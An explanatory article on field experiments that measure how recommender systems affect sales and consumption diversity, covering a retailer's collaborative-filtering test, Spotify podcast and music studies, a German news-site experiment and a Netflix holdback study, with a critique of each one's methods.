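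## A retailer tests "people who bought this also bought"

In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, collaborative filtering concentrated sales, but this result depended on their assumptions about how shoppers choose. Testing it on real shoppers requires a control group that gets no recommendations, and such groups are rare. Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online journal, that most retailers observe customers only after showing them recommendations.

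Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity*, describe an early test with such a group. One of North America's five largest retailers ran it on its Canadian website from 8 to 22 August 2013, with 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products. Their 2019 journal version has the same sample and main findings.

### Three arms on a shopping site

The retailer randomly assigned each visitor to one of three arms for the full two weeks. Visitors in the two treatment arms saw a panel of other products, six by default, on each product's page. In the view-based arm, the panel was headed "People who viewed this item also viewed", and in the purchase-based arm, it listed what buyers of the item had also bought. Visitors in the control arm saw no panel.

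| Arm | Visitors | Buyers | Purchases | Purchases per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 876,301 | 12,851 | 31,409 | 3.58 |
| View-based | 124,770 | 1,904 | 4,687 | 3.76 |
| Purchase-based | 137,167 | 2,019 | 5,170 | 3.77 |

The retailer kept the treatment arms small to limit any unwanted effect on its business. The testing software recognised returning visitors by their internet addresses, cookies and logins, so it could occasionally have counted someone who switched devices as two people.

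Both recommenders used item-based collaborative filtering, one based on views and the other on purchases. Each listed the products most similar to the one on the page, adjusted for the visitor's earlier views or purchases, so two visitors with no history saw the same list on the same page.

### Sales became more concentrated

Lee and Hosanagar measured collective diversity with the Gini coefficient. They mostly counted sales by subcategory, such as speakers or desktop computers, rather than by product. To check whether chance could explain a gap between two arms, they shuffled users between the arms 1,000 times and recalculated the gap each time.

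Across the whole site, the control arm had the lowest Gini and the purchase-based arm the highest, for both page views and purchases. Each treatment differed from control by far more than chance would produce. Lee and Hosanagar report these site-wide figures only in a chart, where all three purchase Ginis lie between roughly 0.76 and 0.82.

They give exact figures for each of the site's 16 main categories. The table lists the eight in which at least one recommender significantly changed the purchase Gini. An asterisk marks changes significant at the 5 per cent level.

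| Category | No recommendations | View-based | Purchase-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 0.65 | 0.76* | 0.72* |
| Baby | 0.78 | 0.83* | 0.79 |
| Grocery | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.66* |
| Home and pets | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80* |
| Movies, music and books | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90* |
| Outdoor living | 0.57 | 0.70* | 0.72* |
| Sports and recreation | 0.63 | 0.79* | 0.73* |
| Toys | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.81* |

Eleven of the 32 comparisons with control were significant, and all eleven showed higher concentration. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results. The Gini coefficient for page views also rose significantly in nine categories with the purchase-based recommender and in six with the view-based one.

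The bottom 80 per cent of products took 37 per cent of sales in the control arm and 27 per cent with a recommender, according to *Powered by Suggestion*, a Carnegie Mellon University news article (Wiker, 2019).

The category figures probably overstate the effect, because an arm with fewer purchases tends to have a higher Gini. Automotive products are an extreme case, with a Gini of 0.912 in the view-based arm and 0.790 in control. The category seems to have 34 subcategories, and three purchases in three different subcategories would also give a Gini of 0.912. Those purchases would be spread as widely as possible, but they would leave 31 subcategories with no sales. The control arm was about seven times as large, so it had sales in more subcategories.

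Lee and Hosanagar allowed for this in the site-wide comparison by averaging over 1,000 random samples of the control arm. They also repeated the analysis with equal numbers of users from each arm and got similar results. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size in any one category.

The two treatment arms were nearly the same size, so this problem barely affects the comparison between them. The purchase Gini, averaged over the 16 categories, was 0.066 above control in the purchase-based arm and 0.040 above control in the view-based arm. The purchase-based arm had the higher Gini in 11 categories, but the difference was significant only in office and stationery.

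Lee and Hosanagar suggest that the purchase-based algorithm may have found better matches, or that shoppers may trust what others bought more than what others looked at. They could not test either explanation because they had no record of which products the panels displayed. Without that record, they could measure what people viewed and bought but not exposure diversity.

### Individual diversity barely moved

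To measure individual diversity, Lee and Hosanagar calculated a separate Gini for each person. Unlike Barlacchi and colleagues, they included every product the person did not buy, so a lower figure does mean a broader or more even mix of purchases. Nearly everyone scores close to 1, because a shopper who buys one or two things has bought almost none of the products on the site.

The average purchase Ginis in the three arms differed by no more than about 0.00005. The treated shoppers' averages were slightly lower, which points towards more variety. Lee and Hosanagar describe the differences as not significant, although their chart marks one of the purchase differences as significant. With the purchase-based recommender, purchases were significantly more varied in baby products and groceries and less varied in toys. The view-based recommender had a significant effect only in groceries, again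 towards more variety.

Most buyers bought only one item during the two weeks, and a single purchase has no variety, whichever arm the buyer was in. Lee and Hosanagar say that a longer test would have helped, but the company could not run one. Even a clear gain in variety might partly reflect buyers purchasing more items, since those in the purchase-based arm bought an average of 2.56 items, compared with 2.44 in the control arm.

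Accounts of this result have often overstated it. In a 2014 conference abstract, *Impact of Recommender Systems on Sales Volume and Diversity*, Lee and Hosanagar wrote that collaborative filtering causes individuals to buy a greater variety of products. By 2017 they wrote only that individual diversity can rise while collective diversity falls. Pappalardo and colleagues nevertheless list the experiment as showing an increase in individual diversity.

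### Exploring in the same direction

The diversity paradox arises when recommendations lead different people to the same new products. Suppose ten shoppers each buy a different toy, and every toy's page recommends the same pack of batteries because many earlier buyers added one. If all ten buy the batteries, each has bought two kinds of product instead of one, but batteries make up half of the group's 20 purchases.

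Hosanagar calls such exploration "highly correlated", according to *The power of recommendations*, a report on one of his lectures in the University of Delaware's UDaily. Collaborative filtering makes this correlation likely because the algorithm can only suggest paths that other customers have already taken.

To look for this pattern, Lee and Hosanagar drew a network of purchases for the control and purchase-based arms. Each point is a subcategory, and its size shows its share of sales. A line joins two subcategories if at least one shopper bought from both, so more lines mean that individuals combined more kinds of product.

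| | No recommendations | Purchase-based |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales, top subcategory | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Share of sales, top five | 10.0% | 14.5% |
| Share of sales, top quarter | 81.5% | 84.0% |
| Lines from the top subcategory | 43 | 61 |
| Average lines, top five | 36.2 | 51.8 |

All of these differences were significant. With recommendations, the leading subcategories took a larger share of sales and had more links to the rest of the catalogue, as in the battery example.

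The results for films were more striking but rested on less evidence. Action was the best-selling genre in the control arm. Comedy sold best in the purchase-based arm, where its share was 11 percentage points larger than action's share in the control arm. More shoppers in the purchase-based arm also bought across genres. But only 993 people bought films in the whole experiment, so the purchase-based arm probably had about 120 film buyers.

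### Selling more while losing share

A recommender can also increase total sales, so a product can lose market share without selling less. Suppose hits sell 60 units without recommendations and niche products sell 40. A recommender then raises sales of hits by 30 per cent, to 78, and of niche products by 10 per cent, to 44. Niche products sell four more units, but their share falls from 40 per cent to 36 per cent (44 out of 122).

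Lee and Hosanagar report that this happened at the retailer. They ranked subcategories from least to most popular and added up purchases per visitor along the ranking. Both treatment arms had a higher total than control at every point. They conclude that producers of niche goods gain if they care about volume, for example because it lowers unit costs, and lose if they care about their share of customers' attention.

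The gain in volume is less certain than the loss of share. In the network analysis, the less popular three quarters of subcategories made up 18.5 per cent of sales in the control arm and 16.0 per cent in the purchase-based arm. Multiplying these shares by total purchases gives a fall from 0.66 to 0.60 purchases per 100 visitors. The two analyses may have adjusted for the size of the arms in different ways, but Lee and Hosanagar do not discuss the discrepancy.

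### How far the loop ran

Lee and Hosanagar trained the recommenders on 60 days of data from the entire website and recalculated the similarity scores every three days during the test, so that new purchases could influence later recommendations. That allows about four updates in two weeks. They do not state whether each recommender learned only from its own arm or from all three.

The feedback loop had little data to act on. Customers in the purchase-based arm made about an eighth of the purchases in the experiment. If sales ran at a steady rate and each update added new purchases to the original 60 days, that arm's purchases would make up only about 2 per cent of the training data by the last update. The figure is nearly the same whether the recommender was trained on purchases from all the arms or only its own, because most of the data comes from the 60 earlier days.

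Those 60 days may also have been free of any recommender's influence. According to the UDaily report, the retailer was not yet using recommender systems before the test, although the report's sample size of 846,000 users does not match the paper's. If that is right, the recommenders learned mainly from people who had found products in other ways.

The rise in concentration is therefore mostly a static effect of adding recommendations to a shop that had none. It supports Fleder and Hosanagar's prediction about the direction of that change. However, the experiment had no arm with a recommender that never updated, and two weeks is too short to see whether concentration keeps growing as the recommender learns from its own results.

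### Compared with what?

Visitors in the control arm could still search the site and browse its categories, so the test measures the effect of adding a panel to those tools. Wan, Kumar and Li (2023), in *How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search Products*, ran a similar experiment at a mid-size US retailer, hiding a panel of four recommended products from the control group. Each extra page that visitors reached through a recommendation replaced 0.12 search pages and 0.65 category pages. Visitors with the panel were more likely to buy, and they bought cheaper products that suited their tastes better. Sales can therefore become more concentrated even while individual shoppers benefit.

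Lee and Hosanagar decided against comparing their recommenders with a list of best sellers because most of the list would be irrelevant on a particular product's page. That comparison is more natural in other settings, and it can reverse the result. Pappalardo and colleagues describe a test at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, where 95 per cent of customers got personalised recommendations and 5 per cent got popular items. Personalisation increased the diversity of sales.

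The same survey covers two tests at an online music store that compared collaborative filtering with no recommendations. Collaborative filtering increased the diversity of sales in one test, and a version of it decreased that diversity in the other. Poleg's *can ai reduce inequality* describes a more recent test at Netflix, which found that an improved recommender lowered concentration.

### Classic collaborative filtering

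The algorithm in the 2013 test was typical of its time. An analytics company told Lee and Hosanagar (*When do Recommender Systems Work the Best*, 2016) that all but three of about 300 firms used purchase-based collaborative filtering. The other three matched products by their attributes.

*A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025) places collaborative filtering among the early methods, before deep learning and the recent move to generative recommenders. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that a generative recommender led to 25.3 per cent higher sales by value than a traditional one on the homepage of 1688, Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, in September and October 2026. The retailer's result is therefore evidence about classic collaborative filtering and may not apply to the systems that large platforms use now.

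Some newer systems still recommend mostly popular items. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) compared several generative recommenders on existing data. One recommended 24,212 popular items and 560 less popular ones, while a model designed to correct this bias recommended 15,372 popular items and 9,400 less popular ones.

In live tests, some generative recommenders have helped niche products. *GenRec* (2026) reports 13 per cent more transactions for less popular items on the homepage of JD, a Chinese online retailer. On the online marketplace 1688, the new model also showed each user more of the less popular items than an earlier generative model did. But both gains are absolute, and niche products can sell more while their share of all sales falls.

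## Spotify compares personal podcast suggestions with popular ones

The retailer's control group saw no recommendations. In a 2019 test by Spotify, the music and podcast streaming service, everybody saw recommendations and only the method of choosing them differed. Holtz and colleagues report the opposite of the retailer's results. Each listener's choices became narrower, while different listeners' choices became less alike.

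### Ten podcasts in one row

The test ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries. All of them had opened the app's home page during the test, and none had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts labelled "Podcasts to Try", fixed in second place from the top of the page.

In the treatment arm, a neural network chose the row's ten podcasts by predicting which ones the user would follow, based on their music listening and demographic details. In the control arm, the row held the ten podcasts most popular with people of the user's gender, age band and country. For example, women in Chile aged 25 to 29 all saw the same ten.

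The row disappeared once a user had streamed or followed any podcast, so it mainly influenced the user's first choice. Spotify built both lists from data collected before the test and did not update them while it ran.

Spotify randomised groups of users instead of individuals. It had already sorted all its users into 10,000 "buckets" based on scrambled versions of their usernames, and it put 86 buckets (405,401 users) in the treatment arm and 94 (447,536 users) in control. Because Spotify reused the same buckets across experiments, users in the same bucket had a shared history of earlier tests. Holtz and colleagues calculated their margins of error by bucket to allow for this.

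### More listeners, each with a narrower mix

| | Popular list | Personal list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.33% |
| Podcast streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.90% |
| Mean entropy, streamers only | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
| Mean entropy, all users | 0.047 | 0.057 | +21.16% |
| Intragroup diversity, streamers only | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini of streams, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

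The personal list increased podcast streams by attracting new listeners. The number of listeners rose by a larger percentage than the number of streams, so the average listener played about 5 per cent fewer podcasts than in the control arm.

Entropy here measures how a person's streams spread over Spotify's 13 podcast categories. The average listener played only about 1.6 podcasts in the two weeks, so the measure is very sensitive to how many category tags those one or two shows had. About 68 per cent of the podcasts on Spotify had a single tag. Holtz and colleagues cannot tell how much of the fall in entropy came from treated users picking shows with fewer tags. They argue that a show with fewer tags is also less varied in content, which is plausible, but creators choose their own tags.

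Intragroup diversity rose partly because entropy fell. A listener whose streams all belong to one category is usually further from the average mix than a listener who samples several, so narrower listening tends to raise intragroup diversity. The popular lists also kept the control arm's score down, because they offered the same ten podcasts to everyone in a demographic group.

Streams also became less concentrated on the biggest podcasts, whereas the retailer's recommenders had made sales more concentrated. Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in algorithm and setting, and to their focus on categories instead of sales. The choice of measure cannot fully explain it, because the Gini coefficient they calculated from streams per podcast still fell.

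A simpler explanation is that the control arms differed. The retailer added recommendations to pages that had none, while Spotify replaced a list of popular podcasts with personal suggestions. In Fleder and Hosanagar's simulations, a best-seller list concentrated sales more than collaborative filtering did, so replacing such a list should lower concentration, and the podcast result fits that prediction.

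### Who counts as a listener

Average entropy rose by 21.16 per cent across all users but fell by 11.51 per cent among those who streamed. The results differ because the average across all users counts non-listeners as zero. The personal list produced 36.33 per cent more streamers, which alone would have raised that average by about 36 per cent. The lower entropy among streamers cut the rise to about 21 per cent (1.363 × 0.885 ≈ 1.206).

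Comparing only the users who streamed is also misleading, because the list affected who streamed. An example with four invented users illustrates this, assuming we could see what each would do with either list.

| User | Entropy with popular list | Entropy with personal list |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ben | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Chloe | Streams nothing | 0 |
| Dev | Streams nothing | Streams nothing |
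| Average of those who stream | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Average of all four | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Ana and Ben divide their time equally between comedy and news whichever list they see. Chloe streams nothing when she sees the popular list and a single true-crime show when she sees the personal one. Nobody's listening is narrower with the personal list, but average entropy among streamers is a third lower because the average now includes Chloe, whose entropy is zero.

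In a real test each person sees only one list, so Spotify could not tell the Chloes in its treatment arm from the Anas. Holtz and colleagues tried to separate them with principal stratification, which divides users into "always takers", who would stream a podcast with either list; "compliers", who would do so only with the personal list; and "never takers", who would not stream one with either. The method assumes that nobody would stream with the popular list but not with the personal one.

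Under that assumption, everyone who streamed in the control arm is an always taker, and the adoption figures imply that about three quarters of the treated streamers are too. Holtz and colleagues estimated how likely each treated streamer was to be an always taker, using a model that predicts streaming in the control arm from age band, gender and account age. They then averaged the treated streamers' results, giving more weight to the likelier always takers, and compared this average with that of the control streamers. Entropy among always takers was 11.29 per cent lower with the personal list, with a 95 per cent interval from 10.00 to 12.26 per cent. Always takers also streamed an average of 0.082 fewer podcasts each.

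This comparison is fairer in principle because it aims to compare the same kind of person in both arms. But it works only if, among people of the same age, gender and account age, always takers and compliers would listen to an equally varied mix when given the personal list. Ana and Chloe could match on all three traits and still differ in how varied their listening would be with that list.

The three traits also poorly predict who starts listening to podcasts. In the paper's regression for streaming, they and the treatment together explain 0.4 per cent of the variation. The weights must therefore be similar for nearly everybody, so the adjusted estimate could not differ much from the unadjusted 11.51 per cent. Holtz and colleagues checked that the arms were balanced within each group, but only on the same three traits, so the check would not have revealed a difference in curiosity.

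If the personal list had no effect on always takers, the compliers' entropy would need to be about 43 per cent below theirs to produce the whole gap. That is a large difference, though a possible one for people who needed a tailored suggestion to try a podcast at all. Some real loss of diversity seems likely, but its size is less certain than the narrow interval around 11.29 per cent implies.

The number of listeners also differs between tables. The adoption figures imply about 48,000, while the entropy regression covers about 76,000, and the paper does not explain the gap. The percentage changes are therefore safer to use than the absolute figures.

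### Listening outside the home page

Spotify logs where in the app each stream began, so Holtz and colleagues could check whether the list changed what people played elsewhere, such as through search or their own library, where both groups had the same options.

Streams from the home page rose by 55.75 per cent and streams from elsewhere by 10.47 per cent. Entropy was 17.70 per cent lower for home-page streams and 3.31 per cent lower for other streams, in each case counting only people who had such streams. Intragroup diversity rose from 0.654 to 0.746 on the home page but did not change significantly elsewhere.

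Holtz and colleagues suggest that personal recommendations may affect users' preferences. A simpler explanation is that people kept listening to shows they had found in the row. Someone who discovers a show there and plays the next episode from their library adds a stream "outside the home page", and because the row disappeared after the first stream, it would encourage this. The selection problem also affects the 3.31 per cent figure, for which Holtz and colleagues did not calculate an always-taker estimate.

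### Two lists that stayed fixed

Each user's ten suggested podcasts stayed the same throughout the test, so the difference between the arms is a static effect. The network could not adapt to what users did during the test, and none of them had a podcast history on Spotify for it to learn from beforehand.

The test measures the first step of the loop, the effect of what a service shows on what people play. Changing ten items in one row raised podcast streaming from the home page by more than half. It also changed the data a later model could train on. The treatment group's log included a third more podcast listeners than it would have with the popular list, and on average their streams covered a narrower mix of categories.

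A recommender trained on that log would start with a narrower record of each listener's tastes. It might then narrow their listening further, depending on how it scores unfamiliar categories and how much it explores. Holtz and colleagues did not test this, and they acknowledge that longer exposure could have different effects from the two weeks they tested.

### Can a firm "course correct"?

Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until 17 July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly once the test ended, and some disappeared. They conclude that firms can "course correct" if personalisation affects consumption in undesirable ways.

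Results from the first weeks after the test give this claim some support. Spotify removed the row for everyone, and the treated users' narrower listening faded. If a first podcast had set off a self-reinforcing cycle through the rest of the app, the difference between the groups should have lasted or grown.

The later weeks are much less informative. In late May Spotify brought back the row with the personal list for all users, including the former control arm, and in early June it began giving podcast rows more prominence for everyone. The control users would then have tended to catch up even if the original effect had lasted. That leaves about three weeks in which a fading effect can mean that people went back to their old habits.

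Two weeks of recommendations in one row is also a very mild exposure to reverse. A service that has personalised its whole home page for years has a log full of choices that its own recommendations influenced, and a replacement model trained on that log would inherit that influence. The experiment supports the claim for short exposure but doesn't settle it for a feedback loop that has been running for years.

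### A German news site with daily updates

*The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) describes an experiment that gave the feedback loop more time to operate. It ran for over 20 weeks, from December 2017 to May 2018, on the homepage of one of Germany's largest news sites. The site randomised each visit, so the same reader could get different versions at different times. In the control version, an editor decided the order of the roughly 80 articles. In the treatment version, the top three articles stayed the same, but an algorithm filled the fourth position with an article from the category the reader was most likely to click on. The algorithm combined the reader's past clicks with what other people were currently reading and updated its predictions every day.

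Claussen and colleagues compared visits by the same reader and found that the fourth position got about 4 per cent more clicks with the algorithm than with the editor. The editor did better for readers with three or fewer earlier visits. The algorithm's advantage reached 18.5 per cent by 50 visits and then levelled off.

To measure individual diversity, Claussen and colleagues calculated two HHIs for each reader across broad categories such as politics and sport, one for treatment visits and one for control visits. For the fourth position, the HHI was 6 per cent higher with the algorithm, which means narrower reading. The gap was small for people with few visits and grew with more visits. It was also larger for readers whose reading was already narrow in November 2017, before the experiment. They present this as causal evidence that algorithms draw people into a "rabbit hole" by reinforcing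 their preferences.

A feedback loop would make the gap grow with visits, but so would ordinary learning by the algorithm. When a reader first arrives, the algorithm has no data about her and recommends whatever is popular. After 50 visits it has data showing that she likes football and recommends football, even if she found all her earlier football stories in positions the editor had filled. The fourth position received only about 3 per cent of the site's clicks, so nearly all the data in a reader's profile came from elsewhere on the site. The gap probably grew much more because the algorithm learned readers' tastes than because readers changed in response to its recommendations.

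Because visits were randomised, both versions also shared one profile per reader, which recorded clicks on the algorithm's suggestions and on the editor's choices. The experiment therefore has no group of readers without the feedback loop, and comparing the versions gives the effect of personalising one position for a reader with a given history.

Selection also affects these figures, because an HHI can be computed only for readers who clicked. The average visit produced 0.027 clicks on the fourth position, or one click in every 37 visits. A reader with a single click gets the maximum HHI whatever her tastes.

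For six days in January 2018, a coding error stopped new clicks from reaching the algorithm. Clicks on its suggestions fell 11 per cent below those on the editor's choices, and the gap widened as the data aged. Claussen and colleagues used the error to estimate how much fresh data increase clicks. They could also have checked whether reading became less narrow when the algorithm stopped updating, which would have been closer to a test of the feedback loop.

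The journal version, by Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024), focuses on clicks and reports a gain of up to 13 per cent from the best combination of editor and algorithm. Its abstract does not mention diversity, and the HHI results above come from the working paper.

### What listeners choose for themselves

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the music listening records of more than 100 million Spotify subscribers over 28 days in July 2019. They divided listening into "organic", such as searches and the user's own collections, and "programmed", such as personalised playlists and radio stations.

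The diversity measure accounts for how alike songs are. A model trained on 850 million playlists gives each song a position in a 40-dimensional space, with songs that people often put in the same playlists close together. The score is the average cosine similarity between the songs a person played and the average position of those songs, so a high score means narrow taste. By this measure, someone who plays a funk song and a Gregorian chant has more varied taste than someone who plays two Beatles songs, whereas entropy over songs would be the same for both.

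For the great majority of users, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening. Users whose listening broadened between July 2018 and July 2019 had moved away from programmed listening. Broad listeners were also less likely to leave Spotify and more likely to start paying for it. Among the most active free users, the broadest listeners were 35 percentage points more likely to subscribe within a year than the narrowest.

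These findings don't show that recommendations narrow taste. As Anderson and colleagues point out, people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. Devotion to music might explain why some people both listen widely and keep paying. "Programmed" listening also includes playlists compiled by editors, which often have a theme and would be narrow without any algorithm. Holtz and colleagues cite the link with subscriptions as a reason to worry about narrower podcast listening, but only if the link is causal.

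The data also cannot show whether the loop narrowed everyone over the year. Individual scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between July 2018 and July 2019. But a correlation compares people's relative positions, so it would be the same if every listener had narrowed by the same amount.

The findings cast doubt on one simulation. Barlacchi and colleagues reported that listening became more even as simulated Last.fm users relied more on recommendations, and that ItemKNN had the strongest effect. When choosing for themselves, the simulated users mostly picked hits and old favourites. Real Spotify subscribers listened more widely when they chose for themselves than in their programmed listening, although the simulation measured evenness over artists and the Spotify study measured musical similarity.

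Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomised test with 540,000 users of the free service who played Spotify's playlists of songs from particular decades. Ranking songs by similarity to the user's taste, instead of by popularity, raised streams by 25.66 per cent among narrow listeners and 10.03 per cent among broad ones. The test did not measure changes in diversity, but it suggests how a feedback loop could affect people differently. A system that learns from streams gains most by personalising for narrow listeners, and in Germany narrow readers also narrowed most.

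### Newer tests of personalisation

Spotify has since tested a podcast recommender built for discovery. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) reports a 21-day test among podcast listeners in English-speaking markets. The treatment added suggestions from a generative model to those the existing system considered, and the added suggestions made up about 34 per cent of what treated users saw. Streams outside people's usual listening rose by 5.4 per cent, and the subset from shows new to the listener rose by 14.3 per cent. Personalisation can therefore lead people to unfamiliar shows when that is the aim. However, the increase includes new shows on familiar subjects, such as a fourth true-crime podcast for a true-crime fan.

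In an A/B test at a Norwegian news publisher, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jorgensen (2025) found that a modest amount of personalisation raised click-through rates, content diversity and coverage of the catalogue, and reduced popularity bias. The improvements in coverage and popularity bias apply to readers as a group, so they could occur even if individuals read more narrowly, as in the podcast test. The gain in content diversity is harder to reconcile with the German result.

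The trade-off between engagement and diversity that Holtz and colleagues propose also looks less general now. *Enhancing Diversity in News Recommendations Increases Click-Through Rates* (Verachtert, Falk and Bauer, 2026) reports that more varied lists on the Dutch news site NU.nl drew more clicks and seemed more relevant to readers. That experiment varied diversity directly. Spotify's personal list differed from the popular one in both relevance and variety, so the podcast test cannot show that people listened more because the suggestions were narrower.

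Newer work also studies recommendations that change during the experiment. In the Netflix experiment behind *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), the treatment group received every improvement the company made to its personalisation algorithms while the experiment ran.

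## Netflix compares a frozen recommender with an improving one

The control groups at the retailer and in the podcast test got no personal recommendations. Netflix has personalised its homepage for many years, so it can also compare older personalisation with newer. It did this in a 60-day experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025. Guy Aridor and five co-authors, all of whom worked at Netflix during the project, report the results in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*.

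### A control group left behind in February

The control arm kept the recommender as it was when the test began. The treatment arm got the same service as most Netflix members, including each improvement to the personalisation algorithms as the company released it. This design, called a cumulative holdback, measures the combined effect of a series of changes by withholding them from one group of users.

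Adding up the gains from separate A/B tests would usually overstate the total gain. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) describes the reason, known as the winner's curse. A company ships the changes that did well in their tests, and some of them did well by luck. Suppose ten changes have no effect and each test has a typical chance error of 0.1 per cent. About five will show a gain, averaging 0.08 per cent. If the company ships those five and adds up their gains, it will record a total gain of 0.4 per cent when the true gain is zero. A holdback avoids this bias by measuring all the shipped changes together on new data.

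Spotify's *Lesson 4*, a guide to its testing software, recommends a different holdback from Netflix's. A group of users stays out of all experiments for a quarter, then half of them receive every change at once for three or four weeks while the other half stay on the old version. The treated users' choices therefore have only those few weeks to influence the recommender, whereas Netflix's treated subscribers had each change from the day of its release.

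The held-back users miss improvements, so Netflix holds back only a small fraction of its members. A single team can spoil the comparison by forgetting to exclude these users from a change, and some infrastructure changes reach everyone anyway.

With a holdback, it is also hard to tell which change caused which effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Two of the Netflix authors also co-wrote it. The paper lists this as an open problem: when a treatment keeps changing, how can researchers estimate the lasting effect of the final version or of any single refinement?

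### What Netflix changed

Netflix builds its homepage in stages. One algorithm chooses and orders the rows, and others order the titles within each row. The changes during the experiment affected both stages and were of four kinds:

- new designs and training methods for the ranking models, such as one model that predicts several kinds of behaviour at once
- different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings in the training data
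- specialised ranking models for particular parts of the product
- updates to the information about users and titles that the models learn from

None of these changes targeted titles by popularity, so any shift between hits and lesser-known titles was a side effect. Netflix designs its recommender to increase engagement, which it treats as a sign that members will keep subscribing, and it had tested each change separately for improvement. The treatment therefore combines changes that had already succeeded by Netflix's own standard. A change that made viewing more varied but less frequent would probably have been left out.

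### Hits lose ground to the middle

Aridor and colleagues sorted titles into three groups by number of plays. "Superstars" are the top 5 per cent, the "middle tail" is the next 45 per cent, and the "long tail" is the bottom 50 per cent. They counted plays from both arms during the experiment, because titles join and leave Netflix so often that earlier rankings would have been out of date. The treatment could have moved titles between groups, but 95 per cent of the long-tail titles in one arm were also in the long tail in the other. Ranking titles by the control arm's plays alone gave the same pattern of results.

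They then calculated what share of each user's plays fell into each group, and compared the arms with one regression per group, in the same form as the podcast study's:

sᵢₖ = αₖ + βₖ·Tᵢ + εᵢₖ

Here sᵢₖ is the share of user i's plays that went to group k, and βₖ is the effect of the improvements on that share. A user with ten plays of superstars, nine of middle-tail titles and one from the long tail has shares of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If β for superstars were −0.005, superstars' share of the average user's plays would have fallen by half a percentage point, and the other two groups would have gained that half point between them. A second set of regressions estimated the same effects for the titles that the homepage showed.

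The regression leaves out users who played nothing, because they have no shares. That selection should matter much less than in the podcast test, because the treatment raised the number of days with at least one play by only 0.21 per cent.

In both sets of regressions, share moved from the superstars to the middle tail, and the long tail hardly changed. The very biggest titles lost the most. The shifts were about a percentage point or less in each group.

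| Outcome | Change from control |
|---|---|
| HHI of recommendations | −5.7% |
| HHI of plays | −1.2% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Viewing hours | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |

N equally popular titles have an HHI of 1/N, so these percentages can be converted into numbers of titles. If recommendations were as concentrated as 100 equally popular titles before, they would now be as concentrated as 106, while plays would go from 100 to 101.

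Unlike the retailer, Netflix recorded what it showed, so the experiment measures exposure diversity as well as consumption diversity. Exposure diversity changed nearly five times as much as consumption diversity. Consumption may have changed less because viewers can search for a hit that has moved down their homepage, and because many plays are further episodes of a series they have already started. Hits may also have lost some slots that few people used.

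Here, the HHI fell while the obscure half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues do not report the Gini coefficient, which might have changed differently.

### When in doubt, show a hit

They explain the shift by noting that a recommender relies more on popularity when its estimate of someone's taste is less reliable. It has accurate data on how popular each title is, but a noisy estimate of how well the title suits a particular viewer. Better algorithms get a more reliable estimate from the same viewing data, so they can recommend less popular titles with more confidence.

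An appendix gives this a mathematical form. The system scores each title as

score = μ + w·η, with w = ασ² / (1 + ασ²)

where μ is the title's general popularity, η is the estimate of the viewer's personal liking for it, and σ² is how much tastes vary between people. The weight w depends on α, the precision of the estimate. α is the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of data about the title, so popular titles start with an advantage.

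Suppose σ² is 1, a hit has a popularity of 2, and a moderately popular documentary has a popularity of 1. The system has no evidence that a particular viewer likes the hit more or less than others do, so the hit scores 2. It estimates that her liking for the documentary exceeds its popularity by 1.8. If α is 1 for the documentary, w is 0.5 and the documentary scores 1.9, so she sees the hit. If an improvement doubles α, w rises to 0.67 and the documentary scores 2.2, so she sees the documentary. An obscure film with a popularity of 0 and an α of 0.2 scores only 0.5 even with an estimate of 3, and doubling α raises its score to 0.86, still far below the other two.

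The prediction that the middle gains most holds only for systems of intermediate quality. In a nearly perfect recommender, people who prefer middle-tail titles already get them, and further improvements mainly help the long tail. In a poor recommender, according to the appendix, the superstars gain most, which would push recommendations towards hits. This last case is hard to reconcile with the formula, because with no information about personal taste, w is 0 and the system already shows the hit to everybody, including those who like it best, so the hit cannot gain any more.

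The prediction is also a weaker test than it appears, because the main version of the model assumes that improvements help viewers find middle-tail favourites more than long-tail ones. The predicted shift follows directly from that assumption.

The engagement results are better evidence that the old recommender had a popularity bias. Viewing rose, and the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title went up by 0.5 per cent. Viewing should have fallen if Netflix had swapped hits for middle-tail titles that people did not want. However, the treatment combined several changes, so one could have raised viewing while another shifted it towards middle-tail titles.

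It is unclear whether the average title was a better match. Viewers gave 0.57 per cent more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3 per cent more titles for at least 30 minutes or to the end. But the proportion of plays that passed the 30-minute mark fell slightly, as did the proportion with a thumbs-up. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were of titles people would otherwise have skipped. When they tried to adjust for this, they could not tell whether the titles had become better or worse matches.

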